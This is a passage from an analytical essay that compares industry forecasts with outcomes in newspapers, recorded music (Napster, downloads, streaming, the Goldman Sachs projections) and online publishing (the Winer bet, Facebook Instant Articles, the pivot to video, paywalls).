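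Newspaper owners are now ending their print editions at different times. Two of Puerto Rico's biggest papers printed their last copies in September 2026 (Coto, 2026, *Two of Puerto Rico's legacy newspapers say they will end print editions*). In Michigan, eight papers will stop printing in December (Roth, 2026, *MLive to end print production of eight Michigan newspapers*). The eight include the *Ann Arbor News*, which its owner closed in 2009 and later brought back, and the papers in Flint, Saginaw and Bay City, which cut their printing days in 2009, seventeen years before ending print. The *Toledo Blade* plans to close altogether on 31 December (Editor & Publisher, 2026, *Toledo Blade files notice of Dec. 31 closure*).

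Newspapers are closing faster. Medill counted 170 closures between July 2025 and August 2026, nearly three a week. Analysts expect newspaper revenue to fall by about 5% in 2026, and the price of newsprint has risen by nearly 18% in a year. Dick Tofel, a consultant who co-founded the investigative outlet ProPublica, expects a "continued, slow bleed" or, if there is a recession, "an enormous number of failures very soon thereafter".

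People made nearly the same forecast in 2009 and were wrong. But newspapers then had years of high profits behind them, and they could cut back their large staffs and seven printed editions a week. Many of today's small owners have little left to cut, so the fact that newspapers survived in 2009 is weak evidence that these owners would survive another recession.

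## Forecasts of music sales from Napster to streaming

Record labels also lost much of their revenue to the internet, but unlike newspapers they later got it back, at least before adjusting for inflation. Their worldwide revenue fell by about 43% between 1999 and 2014, based on the yearly growth rates in *The show must go on* (Bellini, Yang and colleagues, 2020), a Goldman Sachs report. It then rose every year, from $13.1 billion in 2014 to $31.7 billion in 2025, according to Music Business Worldwide's *10 quick (and crucial) takeaways from IFPI's Global Music Report 2026* (2026). IFPI is the labels' international trade body. In the early 2000s analysts expected a recovery far too soon, and by 2008 they were forecasting further decline.

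### What customers pay and what labels receive

Forecasts of music sales are easy to misjudge because the industry counts its income in two ways. Retail figures estimate what customers pay, while wholesale figures record what labels receive after shops or streaming services have taken their share. Streaming services kept about 30% of their revenue, paid labels 55% to 60% and paid music publishers about 10%, according to the Goldman Sachs report *Music in the Air* (Yang, Terry and colleagues, 2016). A subscriber who pays $120 a year therefore adds $120 to a retail total but only about $70 to a wholesale one.

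The RIAA used to lead its revenue reports with retail value. Its report for 2025 was the first full-year report to use only wholesale value, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US wholesale recorded music revenue reached $11.5B in 2025* (2026). The table marks each American figure as retail or wholesale. The figures for 2015 and 2016 come from Audiokorner's *Music Industry Will Hit $41 Billion by 2030* (2017), and those for 2024 and 2025 come from the RIAA's *Year-End Recorded Music Revenue Report '25* (2026).

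| Year | United States ($bn) | World, wholesale ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 14.6 retail | About 25 |
| 2008 | 10.2 retail (an analyst's estimate) | About 17 |
| 2015 | 6.9 retail | 14.8 |
| 2016 | 7.7 retail | 15.7 |
| 2024 | 11.2 wholesale | 29.7 |
| 2025 | 11.5 wholesale | 31.7 |

The world figures for 1999 and 2008 are rough, because they are calculated backwards from growth rates and IFPI revises its older figures. If prices rose by 2.5% a year, 1999's $25 billion would be worth about $47 billion in 2025, so labels' revenue was still about a third below its old peak in real terms.

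Streaming brought in 82% of American labels' revenue in 2025, and paid subscriptions alone brought in 55%. Physical formats made up 12%, and downloads 2.4%. Revenue in the first half of 2026 was $5.97 billion, up 6.9% from a year earlier, according to RIAA's *Mid-Year Recorded Music Revenue Report '26* (2026).

### Forrester on Napster

Napster, which opened in 1999, let people copy songs from one another's computers without paying. In 2000, the research firm Forrester's *Music And Book Industries To Lose $4.6 Billion By 2005* forecast that record labels would lose $3.1 billion by 2005. Executives at the 50 entertainment companies Forrester interviewed planned to protect their files with digital rights management (DRM), software that restricts copying, and to sue people who ignored copyright. Forrester's analyst Eric Scheirer thought neither would work, because a single person who broke the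 protection could share the song with everyone, and lawsuits would only drive people to more obscure services.

Scheirer was right about both file sharing and DRM. Napster had closed by the autumn of 2002, but that December two successors, FastTrack and WinMX, had about 5 million simultaneous users between them. By 2006, after the industry had sued thousands of people, the major networks had about 10 million. These counts appear in *The Effect of File Sharing on Record Sales* (Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf, 2007). By 2008 the four big labels had also committed to dropping DRM from downloads.

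Forrester's forecast loss of $3.1 billion also looks about right. American CD shipments fell by 25% between 2000 and 2005, to 705 million, or about 235 million fewer discs a year. Shops charged roughly $10 to $16 a disc, and at about $13 the lost sales come to about $3.1 billion. The loss would be smaller at wholesale prices, and Forrester didn't specify whether it meant retail or wholesale.

However, Scheirer was wrong about who would benefit. He expected artists to leave their labels, and musicians to gain $1 billion and service companies $2.8 billion by 2005. But the three biggest labels still had 74% of the world's recorded music in 2015, according to Yang and colleagues. Artists' share of these labels' revenue has risen slowly, from 31% in 2016 to 35.5% in 2024, according to IFPI's *Global Music Report 2026* (2026). Scheirer also thought no business that depended on controlling content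 would earn lasting revenue. Subscriptions depend on that control, since listeners lose the music when they stop paying, and they now earn more than anything else labels sell.

That leaves the cause. Scheirer blamed file sharing for much of the loss, and economists still disagree about whether it was responsible.

### Did file sharing cause the fall?

Popular albums attract many buyers and many downloaders, so comparing sales with downloads can't show whether downloading reduces sales. Comparing people who download with people who don't is not much better, because people with plenty of time and little money are more likely to download and would have bought few CDs anyway.

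Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf observed downloads directly, using the logs of two servers on OpenNap, a small network descended from Napster. The logs recorded 1.75 million downloads between 8 September and 31 December 2002. The researchers checked the 260,889 songs that American users had copied against the 10,271 songs on a sample of 680 albums, then compared the results with each album's weekly sales.

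They then needed what economists call an *instrument*, something that changed how much Americans downloaded but had no other effect on American sales, and they chose German school holidays. Germans supplied many of the files that Americans copied, and when German pupils were at home, more files were available and downloads were faster. If downloading displaced sales, an album's American sales should have fallen when the holidays made copying easier.

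The researchers could not distinguish the effect of file sharing on album sales from zero. Even their least precise estimates ruled out a loss of more than 24.1 million albums a year, which was 3% of sales and less than a third of the fall in 2002. When they allowed for the growth of file sharing during the study, the upper limit dropped to 6.6 million. They also noted that households without a computer cut their spending on CDs by 43% between 1999 and 2004, although few of them could have been downloading music. But many families bought computers in those years, and those still without one in 2004 were probably older and poorer than those without one in 1999, which weakens the comparison.

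The economist Stan Liebowitz rejected the study in *Why the Oberholzer-Gee/Strumpf Article on File Sharing Is Not Credible*. He pointed out that the researchers had never released their download data, and that file sharing began just as the industry's finances nearly collapsed. In *The Oberholzer-Gee/Strumpf File-Sharing Instrument Fails the Laugh Test*, he criticized the study's use of German school holidays. He argued that, by the study's own figures, American file sharing would drop to zero if all German secondary pupils were in school. He also calculated that a typical German holiday changed the supply of files to Americans by only 0.14%.

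Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf replied in *The effect of file sharing on record sales, revisited* (2016). They wrote that Liebowitz had counted only pupils aged 12 to 17, which left out hundreds of thousands of older pupils, as well as younger children, 11% of whom downloaded music at least once a week. Germans made up 13.5% of the users in their data, close to the 12.6% that a monitoring company had found on a much larger network. The share of German pupils on holiday ranged from 0% to 100%, and going from no pupils on holiday to all of them added 8.3 downloads per album per week. They considered this increase plausible because a few albums accounted for most of the downloading.

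They have the stronger argument about how many Germans were sharing files. But the effect still seems very large for pupils who were only part of that 13.5%, and nobody else can find out why without the data. Whichever side's figures are right, the method measures only how an album's sales respond over a few weeks, so it would miss a listener who gradually stopped buying CDs because free music was always available. The researchers tried to check for this by looking at the summer months, when students lost their fast campus connections, and found that summer's share of annual sales had not changed.

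Other evidence suggests that piracy reduced sales moderately. In Rob and Waldfogel's survey of American students, every five albums downloaded displaced about one CD sale, but downloads of hit albums displaced none. Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf now say their own finding shows that piracy contributed to the decline but was not its main cause.

Whether Forrester was right about the cause depends on which estimate of file sharing's effect is correct. At $13 a disc, the researchers' limit of 24.1 million albums is worth about $0.3 billion, a tenth of the loss that Scheirer forecast. File sharing grew after 2002, so the figure for 2005 could be higher. But if the limit is even roughly correct, Forrester got the size of the loss right mainly because other things were also reducing sales.

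Forrester changed its mind twice. In 2002, its report *Downloads Did Not Cause The Music Slump, But They Can Cure It* cited a survey of 1,000 people online and denied that downloading had caused the 15% fall in sales over the previous two years. A year later, Forrester reported that half of all downloaders admitted to buying fewer CDs, and it expected lawsuits to help reverse the labels' losses. It forecast a recovery both times, so its view of the cause made little difference to its forecast.

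### Good forecasts of downloads, poor forecasts of the total

Forrester made an impressive forecast of digital music sales in 2002, before Apple opened its iTunes store. The Media Leader's *Digital The Way Ahead For Music Business, Says Forrester* (2002) gives the forecast as $15 million for 2002, $256 million for 2004 and $2,055 million for 2007. CDRinfo's *Digital Music Sales Will Hit $1.7 Billion in 2009* (2004) reports that the rival research firm Jupiter put 2004 sales at more than $270 million, which makes Forrester's forecast for that year about 5% too low.

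The best check on the 2002 forecast for 2007 is a later Forrester report, *Digital Music To Surpass CD Sales By 2012*, which projected that digital sales would grow by 23% a year for five years and reach $4.8 billion. That implies sales of about $1.7 billion in 2007 (4.8 ÷ 1.23^5). The 2002 forecast was therefore about 20% too high, over a period when actual sales grew more than a hundredfold.

Forrester's forecast of the total market was less accurate. It said that digital music would be 17% of the business in 2007, which implies total sales of about $12.1 billion ($2.055 billion ÷ 0.17). Sales were $10.2 billion the next year. Analysts rarely publicised their forecasts of total sales as prominently as their digital figures, but their other figures usually imply the total. Around the start of 2002, Jupiter expected online music sales, including CDs ordered on the web, to reach $5.5 billion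 in 2006 and make up nearly a third of the market, according to ClickZ's *Stop the Music*. That implies total sales of more than $16.5 billion, well above the record set in 1999.

The table lists the American forecasts. Dollar figures are in billions at retail, and percentages are digital music's share of the total. The outcomes for 2007 and 2008 are Forrester's own estimates, so they are a weaker test than an official count would be. The 2008 estimates come from an interview with a Forrester analyst in All About Jazz's *Music Industry in Five Years*.

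| Forecast | Digital, forecast | Digital, outcome | Whole market, forecast | Whole market, outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jupiter, about 2002, for 2006 | 1.6 | About 1.7 in 2007 | Over 16.5 | Under 14.6 |
| Forrester, 2002, for 2007 | 2.06 (17%) | About 1.7 | About 12.1 | 10.2 in 2008 |
| Jupiter, 2004, for 2009 | 1.7 (12%) | 1.8 (18%) already in 2008 | About 14.2 | Under 10.2 |
| Forrester, 2008, for 2012 | 4.8 | Downloads shrank from 2013 | 8.6 for digital and CDs | 6.9 for all formats in 2015 |
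| Forrester, late 2008, for 2013 | 4.0 (41%) | Downloads shrank from 2013 | 9.8 | 6.9 in 2015 |

Forecasts of digital music sales for 2006 to 2009 missed by up to about 20%, some too high and some too low. Forecasts of total sales were always too high. Forrester's digital and total forecasts for 2007 had about the same percentage error, so the digital forecasts were not always more accurate. But Jupiter's forecast for 2009 was at least 39% too high for total sales and slightly too low for digital sales.

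One reason is that downloads let listeners buy single songs instead of whole albums. A listener who wanted two songs from a $15 album could now buy them for 99 cents each, so a legal sale that counted as growth in digital music cut that listener's spending by 87%. Jupiter thought digital music would return the industry to growth, and its own David Card told labels to treat it as one of several "incremental revenue streams". For many customers, however, downloads were a cheaper replacement for the albums they had been buying.

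Forrester's *Legal Music Downloads In Europe Will Hit Nearly €4 Billion In 2011* forecast growth even though it expected much of the increase in downloads to be "straight substitution", with young people moving from albums to singles. Physical sales would fall from €9.1 billion in 2006 to €7 billion in 2011, but downloads would rise from €279 million to €3.9 billion, so the total market would grow by about 16%. World revenue fell by about 24% over those five years, and Europe was a large part of the world market.

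The last row of the table comes from Sonal Gandhi of Forrester, who expected American sales to shrink only from $10.2 billion in 2008 to $9.8 billion in 2013. If she had been right, sales would have had to fall another 30% by 2015 to reach their actual level, though world revenue barely changed in those two years. Her interviewer thought her forecast for digital's share was low, because the label Atlantic had just reported earning 51% of its revenue from digital sales. She answered that Forrester tended to be conservative. Its forecast was conservative about digital music, which was growing, but a more cautious forecast for the whole market would have been lower.

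Gandhi also explained that ringtones and ringbacks, the tunes a caller hears while waiting, made up the part of the market that was neither physical nor digital, about 18%. She did not expect this part to grow, but her figures left it with 19% of the market in 2013, or almost $1.9 billion. In 2025 American labels received $4.2 million from ringtones and ringbacks.

Forrester also forecast the end of discs in *CDs And DVDs To Go The Way Of The LP* (2003). It predicted that downloads would make up 33% of music sales in five years, but they made up about 18%. CDs were still the industry's main source of income worldwide in 2014, according to WIPO's *IFPI looks at a decade of digital transformation in the music industry* (2025). LPs have since recovered. In 2025 they earned American labels $1.04 billion, more than three times as much as CDs, and CD revenue rose by 59% in the first half of 2026.

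### Subscriptions arrive late

Jupiter's forecast of $1.6 billion in digital music sales for 2006 was close, but it was wrong about what people would buy. It expected $1.0 billion to come from subscriptions, which it thought would be the main digital format by the end of 2003. In July 2001 it had forecast $1.2 billion from subscriptions.

In 2003 Steve Jobs, the head of Apple, estimated in a Rolling Stone interview that the music subscription services had about 50,000 subscribers between them. At $120 a year each, those subscribers would have paid $6 million, against the $200 million that Jupiter had forecast for that year. Jobs had a download store to promote and might have chosen a low number, but not one thirty times too low.

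Subscription revenue grew much more slowly than Jupiter expected. According to Yang and colleagues, it was $0.3 billion worldwide in 2010 and $2.3 billion in 2015. At a steady rate of growth, worldwide revenue would have passed $1 billion in 2012 or 2013, so the United States alone was at least six years behind Jupiter's schedule. In 2025 American labels received $6.4 billion from paid subscriptions, more than Jupiter had forecast for all online music sales combined.

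Forrester made the opposite mistake in 2008, when it expected subscriptions to earn only $459 million by 2012 and called downloads the mass market of the future. But IFPI's report for 2025 records a thirteenth consecutive yearly decline in downloads and other digital sales, so their revenue must have peaked in 2012.

The early subscription services were a poor guide to how popular subscriptions could be. Josh Bernoff of Forrester complained in 2002 that customers could not get music from every label in one place, burn it onto CDs or copy it to a portable player. Yang and colleagues attribute the later growth of subscriptions to convenience, personal recommendations and better connections. An analyst who judged subscriptions by their sales in 2003 would have made the same mistake as the newspaper executives who judged electronic news by Viewtron.

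Steve Jobs was also wrong about music subscriptions. He called the subscription model "bankrupt" and said that even the Second Coming might not succeed as a subscription. Elsewhere he explained that people had always bought their music and wanted to keep it. CBS News' *Steve Jobs A Music Visionary?* later praised how precisely he had foreseen the industry's future, including the public's response to subscriptions. The Next Web (2015) revisited the same remarks in June 2015 because Apple was about to launch a subscription service, which had 17 million subscribers by the autumn of 2016. Jobs had given no date, so whether his forecast looked right depended on when a journalist checked it.

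In a June 2002 New York Times interview, the musician David Bowie predicted an "absolute transformation" of music within ten years (Pareles, 2002, *David Bowie, 21st-Century Entrepreneur*). He said music would become "like running water or electricity" and that artists should prepare for a lot of touring. After his death, *David Bowie Predicted the Future of Music Over a Decade Ago* (Ingram, 2016) presented the interview as an accurate forecast.

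Much of Bowie's forecast was right. People now get music much as they get water, though they pay a monthly bill for it, and Yang and colleagues report that touring supplied 80% of the income of the 40 top-earning artists, against 16% from recordings. His timing was too early, since download sales were still at a record high worldwide in 2012 and streaming did not supply over half of labels' revenue until the end of the decade. Ingram left out the next part of Bowie's answer, printed by Business Insider, in which he was "fully confident" that copyright would no longer exist in ten years. Copyright survived, and labels rely on it to charge streaming services for their music.

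Bowie had also hedged by working with a financier in 1997 to sell investors $55 million of bonds backed by his future licensing income. Downloading later reduced the bonds almost to junk status.

### Goldman Sachs and the streaming boom

Yang and colleagues published *Music in the Air* in October 2016, just after the industry had grown for the first time in years. They forecast that streaming services would pay labels $11 billion in 2020 and $28 billion in 2030, up from nearly $3 billion in 2015. Goldman Sachs has since updated the report, so outsiders can check its successive forecasts against IFPI's figures. The revenue figures below are all wholesale.

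| Edition | Forecast | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Streaming earns labels $11bn in 2020 | $11.3bn in 2019 | A year too late |
| 2016 | Streaming earns labels $28bn in 2030 | $22bn in 2025 | On course for 2029 |
| 2016 | Revenue regains its 1999 peak in 2027 | Regained between 2022 and 2024 | Three to five years too late |
| 2017 | 847m subscribers in 2030 | 837m in 2025 | At least four years too late |
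| 2019 | 690m subscribers in 2023 | 680m | 1% too high |
| 2020 | Revenue of $26.7bn in 2023 | About $28.4bn | 6% too low |
| 2024 | Revenue of $33.9bn in 2025 | $31.7bn | 7% too high |
| 2025 | Revenue of $31.4bn in 2025 | $31.7bn | 1% too low |

The date for regaining the peak is a range because the bank's figures for past revenue changed between reports. Its 2016 report shows world revenue falling by 7% or 8% a year from 2004 to 2006, and its 2020 report shows it falling by 2% or 3%. The 2016 report puts the 1999 peak at about $29 billion, and the 2020 report puts it at about $25 billion.

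The early forecasts of subscribers were far too low because the analysts assumed growth would be linear. They estimated that 2% of the world's smartphone users paid for streaming in 2015, added half a percentage point each year, and arrived at 9% in 2030. Like Sanger's thousand articles a month, the increase was a fixed amount, but the number of subscribers had been compounding, rising from about 8 million to 68 million in five years. By 2019 the share was already 8%, according to Bellini and colleagues, although they may have measured it against a different population.

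In 2017 the analysts forecast 847 million subscribers by 2030, according to The Music Network's *streaming to push music industry value to $41b by 2030* (2017). Two years later they raised that forecast to 1.15 billion and their 2023 forecast from 528 million to 690 million, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Goldman Sachs says 1.15bn people will pay for music streaming by 2030*. The old 2023 forecast was 22% too low, and the new one was nearly exact. The 2020 edition gives 589 million as the previous forecast for 2023, so the analysts had either lowered it or counted differently. They then forecast 671 million, which was also close, within about 1%.

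Their revenue forecasts were less often too low. The market already has close to the 847 million subscribers that the bank expected in 2030, but it earned $31.7 billion in 2025, and the forecast for 2030 was $41 billion. New subscribers bring in less money than earlier ones because more of them live in poorer countries. Music Business Worldwide's *Emerging markets, superfans, and price rises* (2025) reports the bank's estimate that in 2024 a subscriber was worth about $8 a year in an emerging market and $31 in a developed one.

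Goldman Sachs's first clear overestimate came in 2024, when revenue grew by 4.8% instead of the 8.9% it had forecast. The bank cut its revenue forecast for 2025 by $2.5 billion, to $31.4 billion, according to Magnetic Magazine's *Slower Streaming Growth Prompts Goldman Sachs to Revise Music Projections* (2025). In *Global music revenues are forecast to double* (2025), it called 2024 the first year in which the whole music industry, concerts included, had fallen short of its expectations. In 2025, revenue grew slightly faster than the reduced forecast, and there were about 1% more subscribers than the bank expected.

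The analysts correctly forecast that labels would gain most from streaming, but their forecasts for individual services were less accurate. In 2016 they named Pandora, an American internet radio company, as a main beneficiary of both subscriptions and free streaming, and recommended its shares. In 2020 they expected the leading services in 2030 to be Spotify, Tencent Music, Amazon Music and Apple Music. The bank warned readers that it sought business from the companies it covered, which gave it a reason to be optimistic about them, but its early forecasts for the industry were too pessimistic.

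In 2016 the bank forecast that labels' revenue would be $35.5 billion in 2030. By 2019 its forecast for 2030 was $45 billion, and in 2025 it was $43.4 billion. If revenue keeps growing at its 2025 rate of 6.4%, it will be about $43 billion in 2030, and if it keeps growing by the same $2 billion a year, it will be about $42 billion. Either way, it will pass the 2016 forecast in 2027. AI-generated music, which the bank estimated in 2025 at about 0.1% of royalties, could change both calculations.

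## What publishers expected from search, social media and paywalls

In 2002 the blogger Dave Winer bet Martin Nisenholtz, an executive at the *New York Times*, that weblogs would rank above the newspaper in Google searches for phrases representing the top five news stories of 2007. A charity of the winner's choice would receive $2,000 plus some interest. Winer thought the news would change so much that informed people would look to "amateurs they trust". Nisenholtz expected them to keep relying on professionals.

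Most publishers at the time assumed that more readers would bring in advertising money, so they looked for readers on Google and then on Facebook. Many began charging for their websites only after those readers had earned them little or had stopped coming.

### Five searches on Google

Long Bets, the website that hosted the wager, used the Associated Press's list of the year's top stories. The table shows the rank of the highest page of each kind, where 1 is the top result.

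| Search phrase | *Times* | Best weblog | Best user-written page | Best commercial news site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia Tech killings | 26 | 10 | 1 (Wikipedia) | 2 (*USA Today*) |
| Mortgage crisis | 2 | 10 | 1 (Wikipedia) | 2 (*Times*) |
| Iraq war | 24 | 5 | 1 (Wikipedia) | 3 (CNN) |
| Oil prices | 172 | 38 | 38 (a blog) | 1 (Bloomberg) |
| Chinese exports | 57 | 3 | 3 (a blog) | 1 (*China Today*) |
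| Average | 56.2 | 13.2 | 8.8 | 1.8 |

Weblogs beat the *Times* by four searches to one, so Winer won and gave the money to the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web. But Wikipedia, which neither man had considered, came first on three of the five searches. It was only a year old when they made the bet.

If the bet had instead compared everything users wrote with everything commercial news sites published, the winner would have depended on the scoring. Users ranked higher in three of the five searches, but commercial sites had a much better average rank, 1.8 against 8.8. Long Bets thought the average answered the real question more clearly. However, commercial sites led on average only because of one search, "oil prices", where the best user-written page was 38th. Without that search, users lead with an average of 1.5 against 2.0. Many people look no further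 than the top ten results, where commercial sites appeared for all five stories, weblogs for four and the *Times* for one.

The bettors had also left a lot undefined, including the date of the searches and what counted as a weblog. Cadenhead (2007), in *Long Bet Winner*, searched for the same phrases on the day the Associated Press published its list, and weblogs won by only three to two. The *Times* ranked 15th for "oil prices" in Cadenhead's count and 172nd in the official one. Long Bets also ignored the *International Herald Tribune*, which the *Times* owned. If it had been included, the *Times* would have won the Virginia Tech search, with the *Tribune* ninth and the top weblog tenth.

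Winer was right that amateurs would compete with professionals, but he had imagined readers choosing individual writers they trusted. The amateurs who did best were mostly anonymous and wrote together. A Google ranking is also poor evidence of trust, because it reflects how Google's software scored a page, and a reader might click on the top result without believing it.

### Facebook's offer to publishers

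*Referral traffic* is visits that reach a site through a link on a search engine or social network. In June 2015 Facebook overtook Google as the largest source of referral traffic for the hundreds of publishers that used the analytics firm Parse.ly. For the next two years each supplied about 35% of visits from identified outside sources, according to Parse.ly's *Facebook declines, Google grows as battle for news audiences continues*.

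In May 2015 Facebook launched Instant Articles, which let publishers put whole articles on Facebook's servers. These loaded up to ten times as fast as links in Facebook's mobile app, which took an average of eight seconds. Publishers kept all the revenue from advertisements they sold themselves and shared the revenue from those Facebook sold. Mark Thompson, the chief executive of the *Times*, hoped to increase the number of *Times* readers on Facebook and deepen their engagement, according to BestMediaInfo's *Facebook introduces Instant Articles* (2015). An executive at the *Guardian* was more cautious, calling it "vital" that publishers benefit over time.

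Griffith (2015), in *Why nine publishers are taking the Facebook plunge*, described the industry's mood as a mix of caution, excitement, fear and resignation. Publishers feared that one company would control how most people got the news, but many joined anyway. The president of Hearst's digital business said it was "just a matter of time", and in September 2015 the *Washington Post* promised to send Facebook every story it published.

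Publishers had a close and discouraging precedent for Instant Articles. A few years earlier, the *Washington Post* and the *Guardian* had built "social reader" apps for Facebook. The apps' audiences collapsed when Facebook changed its ranking software to favour personal posts over outside news, according to Fortune's *How Instant Articles Turned Into Another Facebook Bait-and-Switch* (2017). A forecaster using this precedent would have expected Facebook to promote the new format only as long as it suited the company's plans.

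Publishers were first disappointed by the revenue from Facebook's Instant Articles. In the autumn of 2016 the *Times* compared the format with ordinary links to its own site. The links earned more, and people who came directly to the site were more likely to subscribe, so the *Times* stopped using Instant Articles, according to Digiday's *Facebook faces increased publisher resistance to Instant Articles*. At the end of that year the trade group Digital Content Next surveyed its members, and none reported earning more from Instant Articles than from its own pages (Gruber (2017), quoting The Verge).

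In April 2017 Dan Check, the vice chairman of Slate, predicted that good publishers would keep leaving unless the income improved dramatically, according to Digiday's *Publishers say Facebook can save Instant Articles with better data, subscription tools*. Facebook raised its payments per thousand page views by more than 50% in a year, and Check praised the change in Digiday's *With Facebook’s focus on video, publishers hear less about Instant Articles*, but publishers still left. Columbia University's Tow Center found that 38 of the 72 original partners, including the *Post*, posted no Instant Articles on 17 January 2018, according to CJR's *More than half of Facebook Instant Articles partners may have abandoned it* (2018). One day is a small sample, but the researchers also tracked 14 publishers over a longer period and found a slow decline.

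Facebook reported in June 2017 that 10,000 publishers were using Instant Articles, up by more than 25% in six months. The total could grow while large publishers left because small ones were joining. Parse.ly found that publishers who had adopted the format before February 2017 and stayed with it lost only 6% of their traffic from it by October, while Facebook's referrals as a whole fell by 25%. The forecast that faster pages would protect an audience was therefore partly right, but the audience did not bring in enough money to pay for the articles.

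### Replacing text with video

In June 2016 Nicola Mendelsohn, who ran Facebook's business in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, said that in five years the network would "probably" be "all video". As evidence, she said that daily video views had grown from 1 billion to 8 billion in a year and that people were posting less text every year (Zillman 2016, *Why Facebook Could Be ‘All Video’ in 5 Years*).

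Mendelsohn's forecast ran to the summer of 2021. That July, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that video accounted for "almost half" of the time people spent on the network (*FB Q2 2021 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2021). Mendelsohn was right about the direction but overestimated video's share by a factor of about two. Video's share of posts was probably smaller still, because Zuckerberg measured time and video takes up more time than text.

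Some of the evidence in 2016 was also unreliable. Facebook counted a view after three seconds, and it inflated its viewing figures by 60% to 80%, according to an estimate by the advertising group Publicis. Facebook apologised that September. It also controlled how often people saw video. Its ranking software had begun to favour video in 2015, according to the article in The Verge that Big Medium quotes. Some of the growth Mendelsohn described therefore resulted from a decision that Facebook could reverse.

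Publishers had reason to listen, because their articles were already getting less attention on Facebook. Likes on linked articles from ten leading publishers fell by about 55% between July 2015 and April 2016, and shares fell by 57% (Fortune (2016)). Advertisers also paid more for video than for banner advertisements. Several publishers fired writers and hired video producers, a strategy that became known as the "pivot to video". Fox Sports cut 20 writing jobs in June 2017. In August Mic, a news site for young adults, laid off 25 people. Its founder, Chris Altchek, wrote that visual journalism already made up 75% of the time its audience spent with Mic and would become a dominant format (Poynter (2017)).

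Defenders of the strategy could also point to a Pew survey, cited in TheWrap's *When Digital Media’s ‘Pivot to Video’ Goes Wrong*, in which 46% of Americans preferred to watch the news and 35% preferred to read it. But watching the news includes watching television, so the survey was weak evidence that people wanted video from a website they were used to reading.

The publishers that pivoted to video that summer had at least 60% less traffic in August 2017 than a year earlier, according to CJR's *The secret cost of pivoting to video* (2017). That comparison overstates the damage because it covers only their own websites, and most of their videos ran on Facebook and YouTube. Companies that are already losing readers are also more likely to make such a drastic change. Still, only one in five of Parse.ly's customers lost even half of its Facebook traffic in 2017, and Facebook was only one source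 of visits, so the general decline in Facebook traffic can't explain most of the fall.

A column in The Week, *The great digital media culling of 2017* (2017), predicted that the pivot would "almost certainly fail" as a long-term business. In November 2018, fifteen months after its memo, Mic laid off most of its staff. That fits the forecast, but the cause is less clear. Los Angeles Times' *Video-centric news outlet Mic lays off most of its staff* (2018) argues that Mic had failed to build a sustainable business with $60 million of investors' money and would have ended this way with or without the pivot. Altchek may have been right that people would watch more video, but to prosper Mic also needed advertisers to pay it for that video, and they could buy advertisements directly from Facebook.

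### How the visitors left

Slate disclosed the steepest loss of traffic. Its visits from Facebook fell by 87%, from 28 million in January 2017 to under 4 million in May 2018, according to a Slate article quoted in Hot Air's *The great Facebook crash* (2018). At the peak, Facebook had supplied almost a third of Slate's visits from outside sources. In January 2018 Facebook changed its ranking software again, to put posts from friends and family ahead of posts from publishers. Slate's managers and journalists blamed the loss on Facebook's retreat from news.

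Slate's case is extreme, however, in two ways. January 2017 was the month of a presidential inauguration, when a political magazine would expect many readers. Slate had also been paying a company to share its stories on celebrities' Facebook pages, including that of the actor George Takei, until Facebook banned the practice in early 2018. Facebook gave this as its explanation for Slate's loss of traffic, according to an extract from the same article on the Social Science Research Council's website. Talking Points Memo's *How Facebook Punked and then Gut Punched the News Biz* describes a political site that had never got more than about 10% of its traffic from social networks. Its traffic from them was almost the same in the spring of 2018 as in the spring of 2015. A publisher whose social traffic had collapsed since the peak might therefore have seen little change since 2015.

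Data for 1,350 publishers show a slower decline. Facebook's share of page views from outside sources fell from 27% in January 2018 to 11% in April 2023, according to Press Gazette (2023). But page views from Facebook fell only from 2 billion to 1.5 billion. Page views from the other sources must have more than doubled, from about 5.4 billion to 12.1 billion, and that growth accounts for about two thirds of the fall in Facebook's share.

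The steepest losses came in 2023. In May, Facebook changed how it showed publishers' posts, and referrals dropped so sharply that publishers blamed a software fault. Facebook also closed Instant Articles at about the same time. Its referrals to about thirty leading news sites were 62% lower in August than a year earlier, according to Digiday's *Publishers reckon with declining Facebook referral traffic* (2023). Referrals to the *Sun* fell 84% and those to the *New York Times* fell 66%.

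Google was a more dependable source of traffic over those years. Majid (2023) found in *Search vs social* that search supplied 33% of page views at 546 British and American news sites at the start of a five-year period ending in 2023, and slightly more at the end. Google began putting AI summaries above its links in 2024, after that period.

Publishers gave up hope of benefiting from social media later than the figures would suggest. Tow Center's *Platforms and Publishers* (2019) draws on 42 interviews, most of them with people at 27 news organisations. Through much of 2018, many were still optimistic that working with Facebook and similar companies could support journalism. By early 2019 they were calling the period a "bubble" and saying that "the scale game is over". The interviewees were anonymous and had reason to blame Facebook for their own decisions, but publishers also changed their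 behaviour. Dozens began to charge readers, and the *Times* and the *Washington Post* stayed out of the paid news service that Apple launched in 2019. Thompson, whose paper had joined Instant Articles four years earlier, said accepting Apple's offer would be like helping Netflix build an audience that it could later use to pay its suppliers less.

### Would readers pay?

A *paywall* limits what readers of a website can see without paying. Before 2011 many people thought paywalls could not work for general news, because readers could find much the same stories free elsewhere and a publisher that charged would lose most of its visitors and the advertising they brought. Early attempts seemed to confirm this. Mercury Center stopped charging in 1998. In 2005 the *Times* began charging for its columnists under the name TimesSelect. About 227,000 people were paying by 2007, when the *Times* ended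 TimesSelect because it expected to earn more from advertising on free pages that people could find through search engines.

The *Wall Street Journal* had successfully charged for online access since the 1990s, but Clay Shirky argued in 2009 that it was a poor precedent for other newspapers. He thought financial information was unusual because the people who had it did not want to share it.

In March 2011 the *Times* tried charging again, but let everyone read 20 articles a month free. This largely avoided the trade-off between advertising and subscriptions that had ended TimesSelect. Someone who followed an occasional link from Google or Facebook could still read the article and see the advertisements, and only regular readers had to pay. The sceptics were probably right that most visitors to a news site would never pay, but wrong that a paywall would therefore fail, because a small share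 of a very large audience could provide enough money.

In 2019 the *Times* set a target of 10 million subscriptions by 2025. It passed 10 million subscribers in the third quarter of 2023, according to Business Post's *New York Times beats estimates as subscriber numbers top 10 million*. By then it had bought The Athletic, a sports site with more than a million subscribers. Subtracting those would still leave the *Times* above 10 million by late 2025, when its total passed 12 million (TheWrap's *The New York Times Tops 12 Million Subscribers for First Time*).

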